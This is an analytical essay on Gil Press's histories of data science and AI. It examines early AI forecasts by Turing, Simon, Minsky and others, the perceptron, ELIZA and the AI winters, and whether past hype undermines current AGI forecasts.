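# Gil Press on the history of artificial intelligence and the limits of AI forecasts

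## Gil Press's career and historical writing

Gil Press is a writer on the history of computing and a former research and marketing executive in the technology industry. For many years he contributed to Forbes, where he wrote about the history of artificial intelligence (AI) and forecasts of its future. He doubts predictions that machines will equal or surpass people. His histories are relevant to such predictions because people have long made forecasts about AI, and many are now old enough to check.

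Press's author page on the blog of Ubiquity, an online magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), lists three employers: the survey research organisation NORC, the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, and EMC, which sold data storage systems. A biography at Foreign Policy describes these as senior posts in marketing and research management. Both biographies name Press as managing partner of the consultancy gPress, but neither gives dates.

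Press also kept several blogs, including What's The Big Data?, Pressed Data and Infostory. Many Infostory posts mark anniversaries, such as IBM's introduction of the disk drive in 1956 and the first issue of the New York Sun in 1833. Others are excerpts from other writers under Press's own headlines. In 2016 Press ran an extract from IEEE Spectrum about the Radio Corporation of America, which in the late 1950s thought it had solved the self-driving car problem. Press's headline, "Self-Driving Cars Just Around the Corner: 1958, 1969 and 2016", linked the predictions of 2016 to past hype.

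Press published his histories of AI at Forbes. They include "A Very Short History of Artificial Intelligence" (2016), "114 Milestones in the History of Artificial Intelligence" (2021) and the series "History of AI in 33 Breakthroughs". The text of these columns was not available for this account, which uses only their titles, taken from search listings. The account draws instead on what Press published elsewhere, on writers who discuss him, and on the original documents. It does not cover how other writers received the AI histories.

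In debates over AI forecasts, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, though definitions differ. A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Symbolic AI, which programs explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them, dominated the field in the years after the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. Connectionism trains networks of simple connected units on examples, as the perceptron did in the late 1950s. The ELIZA effect, named after a 1960s chatbot, is the tendency to credit a program with understanding because its words seem human. A hype cycle is a run of inflated expectations about a technology followed by disappointment. An AI winter is a period when funding for and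 interest in AI fell sharply after unmet promises. A reference class is the set of past cases that one compares with a new case to predict it.

### EMC and the "Big Data conversation"

Press's profile on Infostory begins, "I launched the Big Data conversation". "Big data" is a loose term for data sets too large for ordinary tools and for the business of exploiting them. The claim is worth testing, partly because Press's own method is to ask who did something first.

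EMC paid for early attempts to measure how much information the world produces. In one of these, Lyman and Varian (2000), at the University of California at Berkeley, estimated that the world produced between one and two exabytes (billion gigabytes) of unique information a year, or roughly 250 megabytes per person. Feder and Friedman (2001), reporting for the New York Times, wrote that EMC was quick to pitch the study to Wall Street, together with analysts' projections of spending on storage. They also asked what would happen if such projections proved wildly inflated. EMC's chief executive, Michael Ruettgers, replied that people would keep everything, because "It's going to take too much energy to throw things away."

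Lyman and Varian repeated the exercise in *How Much Information?* (2003), and EMC shared the cost with Microsoft Research, Intel and Hewlett-Packard. Four years later, EMC sponsored *The Expanding Digital Universe* (Gantz, Reinsel et al., 2007), a white paper from the market research firm IDC. The paper estimated the digital information created, captured and copied worldwide in 2006 at 161 exabytes and forecast 988 exabytes for 2010.

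Press's own role in these studies is less clear. The front page of the 2000 Berkeley study lists Lyman, Varian and three research assistants, and includes thanks to EMC as a company. IDC's title page lists nine people. Press appears on neither page. This is weak evidence against a role, because executives who commission or promote a study seldom appear on its title page, and the chapters of the Berkeley study have their own acknowledgements. The documents confirm only that a company Press worked for paid for the studies, not that Press conceived or ran them.

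The claim is wrong if it is about the term "big data". The econometrician Francis Diebold looked into the term's origin after a doctoral student told him that he, Diebold, had coined it in a 2000 conference paper. In *A Personal Perspective on the Origin(s) and Development of "Big Data"*, Diebold (2012) concluded that he had not been the first to use it. The term probably came out of lunch-table conversations at the computer maker Silicon Graphics in the mid-1990s. The company used the phrase in an advertisement in *Black Enterprise* magazine in March 1996, and its chief scientist, John Mashey, was giving talks on the subject by 1997 or 1998.

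Press has a better case for having launched a "conversation," which is vaguer than a term, because EMC's studies put figures on the growth of data years before the phrase caught on. Perceptual Edge's *If Big Data Is Anything at All, This Is It* dates the phrase's wider use to a special report by Kenneth Cukier in The Economist in February 2010, and describes what followed as the decade's most successful marketing campaign in information technology. EMC joined in, putting "Big Data Opportunity" in the headline of *World Data More Than Doubling Every Two Years* (2011), a press release for a later IDC study. Press may well have helped to start public discussion of how fast data was growing, but the only evidence that he launched it is his own statement.

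### How Press builds a timeline

Press's method is easiest to see in a list he posted on his blog on 26 April 2012. *A Very Short History of Data Science* (Press, 2012) sets out to trace the term "data science", attempts to define it, and some related developments. The newsletter KDnuggets published an excerpt. Press asked readers to send in anything he had missed, and repeated the request on the ACM blog in Ubiquity's *Milestones in the Evolution of "What is Data Science?"* (2012). The full list, as carried by SmartData Collective, has 22 dated entries from 1974 to September 2011. Most are quotations with a line of introduction and little comment from Press.

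The first entry is *Concise Survey of Computer Methods*, a 1974 textbook by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur. Press quotes its definition of data science as "The science of dealing with data, once they have been established". Naur left it to other fields to determine what the data represent. Press also notes that the preface refers to a 1968 course plan on "datalogy", a precursor of the term "data science".

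The meaning of "data science" has changed by the entry for 2001. William Cleveland, a statistician then at Bell Labs, proposed expanding statistics and renaming it data science. He complained that computer scientists knew too little about analysing data and statisticians too little about computing. His plan listed six areas for a university department, and the first was multidisciplinary investigation, which meant working on the subjects that Naur had left to others.

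In the last entry, from September 2011, DJ Patil recalled how he and Jeff Hammerbacher, who were building data teams at LinkedIn and Facebook, chose a job title for their staff. "Business analyst" seemed too limiting, and "research scientist" suggested people whose work might take years to reach a product, if it ever did. They settled on "data scientist". According to another of Press's entries, the US National Science Board had counted librarians and archivists as data scientists in 2005.

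In the list, "data science" refers in turn to data processing, a reformed statistics, the care of digital collections and a job in Silicon Valley. Press's method works best here because the quotations show, without any argument from him, that the term was unstable.

Two months later, in *How Data Became Big*, Press (2012) introduced a similar history of big data, covering attempts to measure the growth of data and various "firsts", and again asked for corrections. Forbes published the timeline, and Perceptual Edge credits it for most of the historical references in its own account of the term "big data".

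### What a list of dates can establish

A dated quotation in a timeline proves that someone had used a term by that date, but not that they were the first. Alvarado (2023), in *Data Science from 1963 to 2012*, found the phrase "data science" eleven years before Naur's book, in the name of the Data Sciences Laboratory that the US Air Force set up in 1963. The laboratory worked on pattern recognition, machine learning and neural networks, and its first report described artificial intelligence as important to military decisions. A company called Data Science Corporation dates from 1962.

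Press had not called Naur the first and had asked for additions, so this is the kind of correction he invited. His April 2012 list also omits two items in Alvarado's bibliography with "data science" in the title, a 1977 technical report by Emanuel Parzen and a 1997 piece by Jeff Wu. Press places the 1996 meeting of the International Federation of Classification Societies in Tokyo, but according to the published proceedings it was in Kobe.

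Searching for a phrase can also turn up the words without the idea, so someone has to decide which uses count. Diebold found "big data" in the comments of a 1987 computer program and in a 1989 newspaper article about junk mail, but set both aside because neither writer had the later phenomenon in mind. Feder and Friedman wrote in 2001 of "big data users" who were hiring consultants, and probably meant big users of data. Uri Friedman, in *Big Data*, a timeline for Foreign Policy, credited the first use to two NASA researchers in 1997, but the phrase had appeared in the Silicon Graphics advertisement a year earlier.

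A historian also has to decide where to start. According to a VMware company blog, the later Forbes version of Press's history of data science goes back to "The Future of Data Analysis", a 1962 paper by the mathematician John Tukey. That is a reasonable place to begin a history of the idea, but starting with the term would produce a different history. The choice matters for AI too, because its history could start with the name, the first programs or much older speculation about thinking machines.

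A timeline can also show continuity, provided its entries are linked by more than their order. Press's list records a 1989 workshop on discovering knowledge in databases and its conversion into an annual conference in 1995, so readers can trace a single institution over time. The entries on Naur and Cleveland are a few lines apart, but neither indicates that Cleveland had read Naur.

Alvarado goes beyond dates to argue that people kept reaching for the term "data science" because instruments and satellites produced more data than computers could process, a mismatch that never went away. His evidence is the Air Force laboratory's stated reasons, particularly its complaint that immense amounts of visual data remained unevaluated for lack of processing capacity. He adds that a name can itself have effects. Once "data science" became fashionable after 2008, people who had avoided the label began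 to adopt it, which complicated its meaning. He concedes that the history of a term is only part of the history of the thing it names, but considers it an easier place to start.

A timeline is most likely to mislead about the rate of progress. Of the 22 entries in Press's list, 12 date from 2009 to 2011 and only 5 from before 2000. Much of the late material is blog posts and online articles, which were recent and easy to find when Press compiled the list, so the number of entries does not show that data science advanced many times faster in those three years.

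Even entries that consist of measurements can mislead in this way. For the Berkeley figure for 1999, Lyman and Varian tried to count unique information, while the IDC figure for 2006, from Gantz and colleagues, included copies. Together the figures suggest that the world's yearly information grew about a hundredfold in seven years, but the choice of what to count can produce a difference that large without any growth. In the Berkeley study itself, the estimate for personal computer disks is 766,000 terabytes before the adjustment for duplication and 7,660 after it.

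EMC's *Groundbreaking study forecasts a 988 billion gigabytes of digital information created* (2007) presented the IDC paper as the first to measure and forecast the digital information that the world creates and copies. Seven years earlier, also with EMC funding, Lyman and Varian had estimated the yearly production of both originals and copies for the most common media, and had acknowledged an earlier study by Michael Lesk. The claim to be first therefore holds only if it is limited to forecasting and to digital information.

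The number of entries in a history of AI, whether 114 milestones or 33 breakthroughs, depends on what the compiler chose to include. The spacing of the dates does not measure how quickly machines were improving.

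## Early AI promises and what became of them

Between 1950 and 1970, AI researchers made several forecasts with deadlines, which are easier to check than a list of milestones. People who doubt today's predictions often cite these forecasts, much as Press compared old promises of self-driving cars with those of 2016. Nearly all of them missed their deadlines, though some came true decades later. The cuts in research funding that people remember as the penalty for these failures often had other causes.

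### Turing's imitation game

The oldest of these forecasts comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaces the question "Can machines think?" with a game for three people. An interrogator in another room reads typed answers from a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, so the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person. People now call this the Turing test.

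Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer with storage for about a billion binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. This target was modest, since an interrogator guessing at random would be right half the time, and the machine had to fool people in only three games out of ten.

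Computers had that much storage well before 2000, but they still conversed badly. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from about 2000, describes its author's experience judging the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Turing's game. Each terminal kept to one topic, which should have helped the programs, but the judge could always tell program from person after a couple of questions. When the judge pressed one program for an opinion on declawing cats, it answered that guinea pigs are about as smart as cucumbers.

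A machine could win the game without thinking, because the interrogator's verdict depends on how easily the interrogator is fooled as well as on what the machine can do. Turing did not offer the game as proof of an inner process, and he called the original question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion." He conceded that a machine might do something that ought to be called thinking but lose because it was so unlike human thought. He replied that this need not trouble anyone if a machine could be built that played well.

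Other critics objected to using human behaviour as the standard at all. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM), the historian Thomas Haigh quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who thought Turing's question of whether machines can think was about as relevant as whether submarines can swim.

### The Dartmouth workshop

The field got its name from a funding application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for two months' work by ten men at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. Their central conjecture was that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The group would try to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They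 thought a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these in a summer. They thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that took full advantage of computers' capacity, rather than the capacity itself.

The Rockefeller Foundation was cautious. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, John McCarthy, the mathematician who led the application, asked for $13,500 for two months, and the foundation's Robert Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks. In his letter, Morison called the grant a "modest gamble" on a field still hard to grasp. Other accounts give different figures for the request, but the archive holds the correspondence.

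The workshop achieved little in itself. McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, recalled that most people came for short periods that did not all overlap, and that "There was no real joint work." Only two parties brought results from working programs: Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw, whose program proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel, whose program learned to play checkers. McCarthy traced a later geometry program and part of the programming language Lisp's origin to the workshop. He thought the workshop's main effect was to name the subject and state its goal openly.

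McCarthy had hoped to have a model of a thinking machine "fairly close to the stage of programming" by that summer, according to Hertog (2026) in Dartmouth's alumni magazine. That hope failed, but the conjecture has no deadline, so one poor summer could not refute it. Hertog adds that research funding dried up when the workshop failed to deliver, but this does not fit the record of the following decade. Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, in Communications of the ACM, describes generous military support in the 1960s for the AI laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford.

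### The predictions of Simon and Minsky

The most quoted forecasts come from a 1957 speech that Simon delivered and had written with Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces long passages from it. Simon warned that successful programs of the kind he had in mind were "still very few", and then made four predictions for the next ten years:

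- A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

The chess prediction is the easiest to judge. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, forty years after the speech and thirty years after the deadline. No computer had proved an important new theorem by 1967 either, though AI systems have done so since. The other two predictions are harder to judge because Simon and Newell did not say which critics would decide or how to count psychological theories.

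Simon never disowned the predictions. In 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport wrote to ask him where the chess prediction had appeared. In their emails, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. This is a fair verdict on chess and theorems if only the direction counts, but Simon and Newell had included "within ten years" in all four predictions.

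Simon went further in 1960. As Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM, Simon wrote that machines would be technically capable of replacing people in every function in organisations in "much less than 25 years". He also expected the brain's problem-solving and information-handling abilities to be duplicated within a decade. Neither happened on time. Haigh exaggerated the forecast in a later column for the same magazine, writing that Simon had predicted "general-purpose superhuman intelligence within a decade". The passages Haigh had quoted earlier are about matching people, not surpassing them.

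Marvin Minsky, who helped write the Dartmouth proposal and later ran MIT's AI laboratory, declared in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, according to American Heritage. By 1982 he was calling it one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

Minsky's most famous forecast is less well sourced, because it comes from a journalist's report. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) was a Life magazine feature about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could push a ramp up to a platform, climb it and shove a block off. Darrach quotes Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human "in from three to eight years", or by 1978 at the latest. Many of Minsky's colleagues thought this too optimistic, and a common request was "give us 15 years", which would have meant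 1985. Darrach was not a careful reporter (he calls Turing "Ronald"), so the exact words may not be Minsky's. But the colleagues' longer estimate was also wrong, and Darrach reports that all of them expected such a machine eventually.

### The perceptron and what one unit cannot do

McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon all came to favour symbolic AI over connectionism. A connectionist network stored what it learned in the strengths of its connections, not in rules a person could read. The best-known early network was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed at Cornell University with money from the US Navy.

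In its simplest form, a perceptron takes several inputs, multiplies each by a number called a weight, and adds up the results. If the total exceeds a threshold, the output is 1, and otherwise it is 0. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the output is 1 when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and b is the threshold with its sign reversed. Training changes these numbers only after a mistake. If the output was 0 and should have been 1, the procedure raises b and the weights of the inputs that were on, so the same example will produce a higher total next time. If the output was 1 and should have been 0, it lowers them.

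The publicity for Rosenblatt's machine exaggerated what it could do. On 13 July 1958 the New York Times ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", and Rosenblatt told the paper that the machine would "grow wiser as it gains experience". Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* describes the machine, the Mark I, which the Navy had paid for. It filled a room and had 400 light sensors, but in effect it imitated a single neuron. Film from the mid-1960s shows a researcher training it to tell men from women in photographs, using a switch marked "wrong" and "right". It classed George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman, presumably because of his hair. The headline exaggerated by calling the machine a "brain", but the machine did learn from its errors, which was new and impressive for the hardware of the time.

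A single unit of this kind has a limit that no amount of training can remove. The function "exclusive or" gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. To compute it, a perceptron would have to satisfy four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so b ≤ 0.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ + b > 0.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ + b > 0.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

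Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is zero or negative, −b is at least zero, and w₁ + w₂ + b is therefore greater than zero. That contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights works.

Three units can compute exclusive or, which one unit cannot. The first gives 1 if at least one input is 1, and the second gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. The third gives 1 when the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.

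### Why neural networks declined and returned

One account attributes the decline to *Perceptrons* (1969), in which Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert proved a series of limits on what perceptrons could compute. On this account, researchers and sponsors then gave up on networks. The other account is that the work had already stalled. Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) has a section on a "crisis of early neural networks" before the one on how the dispute with symbolic AI ended. He dates the end of that dispute to the late 1960s. He argues that evidence alone never closes a scientific controversy, because the losing side can always interpret it differently, and that one side wins by gathering allies and resources.

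The mathematics fits the second account better. The exclusive-or proof could hardly have ended the field by itself, since a network with a few extra units can compute exclusive-or. Training those units was harder. Rosenblatt's correction requires knowing what a unit should have produced, but the examples give the right answer only for the final output, not for units in the middle of the network. The book may still have mattered a good deal by giving people a respectable reason to leave a field that had produced few results.

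Symbolic AI then came to dominate AI teaching. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh found that Patrick Winston's leading 1977 textbook never mentioned connectionism and that Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed it in two sentences.

Olazaran dates the reopening of the controversy to the late 1980s. It centred on back-propagation, a method that works backwards from the error in the output to estimate how much each connection contributed, and so supplies corrections for the middle units. In the same period, Yann LeCun's team at Bell Labs trained networks to read handwritten ZIP codes. According to Smithsonian magazine, wider success had to wait for more storage, graphics processors that could do thousands of calculations at once, and the mass of examples on the internet. The Dartmouth proposal was therefore wrong, at least about networks, to play down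 the lack of machine capacity.

Sceptics were wrong about artificial neural networks too. Around 2000, American Heritage described them as "extremely crude simulations" that faced huge limitations. That was fair at the time, but in the 2010s neural networks exceeded expectations in one application after another, including the game of Go and the prediction of protein structures.

### ELIZA and its users

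During the dispute over perceptrons, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, now recognised as the first chatbot. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist using Carl Rogers's approach, in which the client leads. Weizenbaum chose the role because such a therapist can keep a conversation going while knowing almost nothing about the world.

Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* explains how ELIZA worked. The program scanned the typed sentence for a keyword and applied the rule attached to it, which usually turned part of the sentence into a question. For example, it replaced "I am" with "How long have you been" and repeated the words that followed, whatever they meant. If no rule applied, it used a stock phrase such as "please go on", which encouraged the user to type something with a keyword in it.

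Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some people were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He later recalled that his secretary asked him to leave the room when she first tried the program. In 1976 he wrote that even brief use of a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". These reports are thin evidence for such a strong conclusion. They do not show how common the reaction was, and the secretary may simply not have wanted her employer to read what she typed.

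Both experts and ordinary users alarmed Joseph Weizenbaum with their reactions to his program ELIZA. In *From Joseph Weizenbaum to ChatGPT*, Floyd (2023), a friend of his who had seen people use the program, lists three reactions that shocked him: practising psychotherapists thought it could be developed to automate therapy, users confided in it as if it were a person, and many people took it for a step towards a general understanding of language.

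People respond to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, much as they did to ELIZA. They still confide in chatbots, become attached to them, and take fluent replies as a sign of understanding. But the two programs work differently. ELIZA followed rules that its programmer had written, gave the same results for the same input, and lost its mystery once someone explained it. ChatGPT runs on a neural network trained on an enormous body of text, and Floyd points out that even specialists cannot predict its answers or explain them in terms of rules.

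Weizenbaum could print ELIZA's rules to show that it understood nothing, but nobody can do the same for ChatGPT. The ELIZA effect is a good reason to distrust the impression that a chatbot understands, but finding out how capable the chatbot is requires tests with answers that can be checked.

### What caused the AI winters

Simon and Newell's ten-year deadline passed in 1967, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) was still funding AI generously, so the dates do not support the idea that broken promises led directly to the AI winters. Early AI was vulnerable for other reasons too. Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM that the work was concentrated in a few laboratories, needed expensive computers, and had produced little that anyone could sell, so its success or failure depended on a handful of government sponsors.

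Machine translation is the clearest case of funding depending on results. In 1966 a panel sponsored by the US Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA published a damning report on the field's progress, and American funding dried up.

The Science Research Council commissioned a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. Histories often blame the report for the collapse of British support for AI, but it was partly a product of the decision it is supposed to have caused. In the same year, the US Congress barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose. Legislators did this because they were worried, in the Vietnam years, about the military's influence over universities, not because AI researchers had missed deadlines.

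Haigh doubts that there was a general AI winter in the 1970s. Membership of the ACM's special interest group on AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, years that many accounts treat as the worst of the slump. This growth is hard to reconcile with a field in decline, although membership measures interest rather than funding, and Haigh acknowledges that the leading laboratories may have suffered.

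The winter that began in the late 1980s was real, and followed a boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from interviews with specialists. The showpiece was XCON, which worked out the configuration of computers for Digital Equipment Corporation, one of Press's former employers. The company said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Governments joined in, partly from fear of a large Japanese computing project. In 1983 DARPA (formerly ARPA) began a programme for which it promised Congress direct military uses, with a self-driving vehicle as a test case.

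At a 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale warned that excessive expectations for AI could end in disaster. In his worst case, autonomous vehicles would fail, companies would lose interest and funding would disappear. He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter".

Much of this came true. As Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM, DARPA gave up its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987. This is the closest the history comes to a broken promise followed by a loss of funding, although the Reagan administration's budget cuts also played a part and DARPA's work on speech recognition was going well. The market for expert systems failed because of the cost of upkeep. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems, and few other companies could afford anything similar. The slump did not reach South Korea, where AI publications and funding rose steadily through the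 late 1980s and early 1990s.

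## Whether past hype counts against present forecasts

Apart from columns reprinted from Forbes, Press's blog Infostory contains little about AGI, superintelligence, existential risk or jobs, but he did write there about forecasting in general. In a post that seems to date from early 2011, he remarked that many predictions are "what the forecasters want the future to be" or an extension of what they find familiar. Another post describes a 1969 film by the British Post Office's research station about telecommunications in the 1990s. Press wrote that its makers had predictably extrapolated from the telephone network of the 1960s.

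Press came closest to discussing AGI in an undated Infostory entry that recommended a "great cover story" in IEEE Spectrum on the failed predictions of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. On jobs, he quoted a sceptical forecast that proved wrong. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman expected demand for computing specialists to slow and then fall, and thought that in ten years "the phrase information economy will sound silly".

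These remarks show a distrust of forecasters, but they are not a case against AGI. The argument from past hype is a general one that many writers make, and the version below is not Press's own:

- Earlier forecasters of human-level AI were confident and wrong.
- Today's forecasters resemble them in the ways that matter.
- Today's forecasts therefore deserve little trust.

### How wrong the early forecasters were

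*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) is the fullest check on the early record. Luke Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of the field, traced many forecasts to their original sources and read them in context. He worked for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder investigating the risks of advanced AI, which had some reason to want AI forecasts taken seriously. But he quotes the sources at length, so readers can check his judgement.

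Muehlhauser found that overconfidence about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but also that later writers exaggerate it. One of his examples is Simon's much-quoted 1960 forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI. This is a weak defence, because people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. Simon was still wrong about what machines would be technically able to do.

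Muehlhauser has a stronger case about the forecast that Life magazine attributed to Minsky, of a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied making it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent time with the reporter at Stanford, said that many of the article's quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context". The "15 years" that the article attributed to Minsky's colleagues is doubtful for the same reason. This doubt doesn't apply to Minsky's 1967 forecast that the problem of AI would be substantially solved within a generation, because he published it himself.

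Famous quotations also poorly reflect what most researchers thought. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. About 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and the largest group, 42 per cent, said more than 50 years, which meant after 2022. Nobody seems to have asked how sure they were, so the survey does not show that those who gave earlier dates were confident.

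Muehlhauser says that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because earlier failures had made them cautious. The boom of the early 1980s was about expert systems for narrow commercial jobs. So experts made one wave of failed forecasts of human-level AI, rather than one every decade.

Larger collections of forecasts provide less evidence than their size suggests. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, found that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had already failed. The most common answer in both groups was that AI lay 15 to 25 years ahead. This is a good reason to doubt that expertise helps much in predicting when AI will arrive. But about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts in a collection Muehlhauser examined came from three sources: the earliest AI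 scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. These forecasts are not independent, because people who share ideas tend to share mistakes.

A run of missed deadlines is evidence that forecasters were bad at dates, but it reveals little about how far off a machine is. Until the machine exists, every expired forecast of it has failed, whether the machine is a year away or impossible. In 1996, Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion had been wrong for almost thirty years, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov the next year.

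### Choosing a reference class

Today's enthusiasts sound like their predecessors, but hype and real progress can happen at the same time. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes hype as cyclic, with each new group sincerely believing that it has solved AI for good, and counts generative AI and humanoid robots as the two current cases. When he reread something he had written at 33, though, he found that he had been optimistic about AI while fully aware of the hype around him, and he concluded that his optimism was "well founded as it turned out".

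*The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) reports a regular cycle since 1958, in which dramatic early successes lead to philosophical criticism and then to unexpected difficulties or stagnation. But a thirty-year cycle could have been completed only twice in that time, which is too few times to show that it is regular.

It is more useful to ask why the early forecasts failed and whether the same causes still apply. Muehlhauser's sources suggest two reasons. Some researchers thought a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. Many also thought they would learn how people think within years, and could then build machines that thought the same way. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, adds that techniques that impressed people on toy problems in the laboratory failed to scale to practical work.

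Two of these causes apply much less today. Engineers can train a neural network without first working out how people think, and such networks are now in practical use. The mistake about chess is harder to rule out. Present systems do best at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and it may again be wrong to assume that success there will carry over to everything else.

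The best measurements for judging this come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, but Simon and Newell had no comparable measurements in 1957, when they were extrapolating from a handful of programs.

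The same researchers found that models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, is hard to apply where nobody can quickly tell whether a result is good, as with the choice of a new research direction. Anyone who extends METR's curve to all intellectual work runs the risk that Press saw in the Post Office film, of assuming that the future will be more of what we can already measure.

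Still, checkable work now includes problems far beyond chess. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can be made true or false so that every three-term clause in a logical formula is satisfied. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations. Clever methods do better than trying them all, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the worst-case time for any method would still grow exponentially, as at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c greater than zero. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed this hypothesis.

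In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis with a machine-checked proof. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Fortnow (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and one of its models had found the core algorithm without human input. These were actual results on a serious problem, so they make the comparison with the promises and toy problems of the 1960s much weaker, at least for mathematics. They do not show that the same systems can handle work without checkable answers.

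Sceptics' forecasts can also rest on reasons that turn out to be wrong. A 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, based its forecast partly on the claim that progress was "pretty slow and incremental". METR's measurements contradict that claim, although the forecast itself cannot be proved wrong until 2030.

### Three separate doubts about AGI

Critics of AGI often conflate three claims: that the term is ill defined, that AGI is far off, and that talk about it benefits the people who promote it. None of these follows from the others, so each needs its own evidence.

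The complaint that AGI lacks an agreed definition is correct. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, calls definitions of AGI "all over the map". Some people mean human-level intelligence, others mean better-than-human thinking in every area, and others mean only the kinds of thinking that matter to the economy. According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), some writers were already claiming in 2023 that large language models embodied AGI. A vague term makes forecasts hard to score, but it isn't evidence that AGI is far off. AGI has already arrived under a loose enough definition, so anyone trying to show that it is far off must first choose a stricter one.

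People who expect a long wait for AGI usually argue that a necessary idea is still missing. A New York Times article, excerpted in Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*, quotes Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere, as saying, "The technology we're building today is not sufficient to get there". The article concedes that the new idea could come tomorrow, but says the industry would then need years to develop it. So even if Frosst is right about the technology, we cannot infer from his claim when AGI will arrive. His claim could also be true even if AGI had a precise definition and nobody stood to gain from it.

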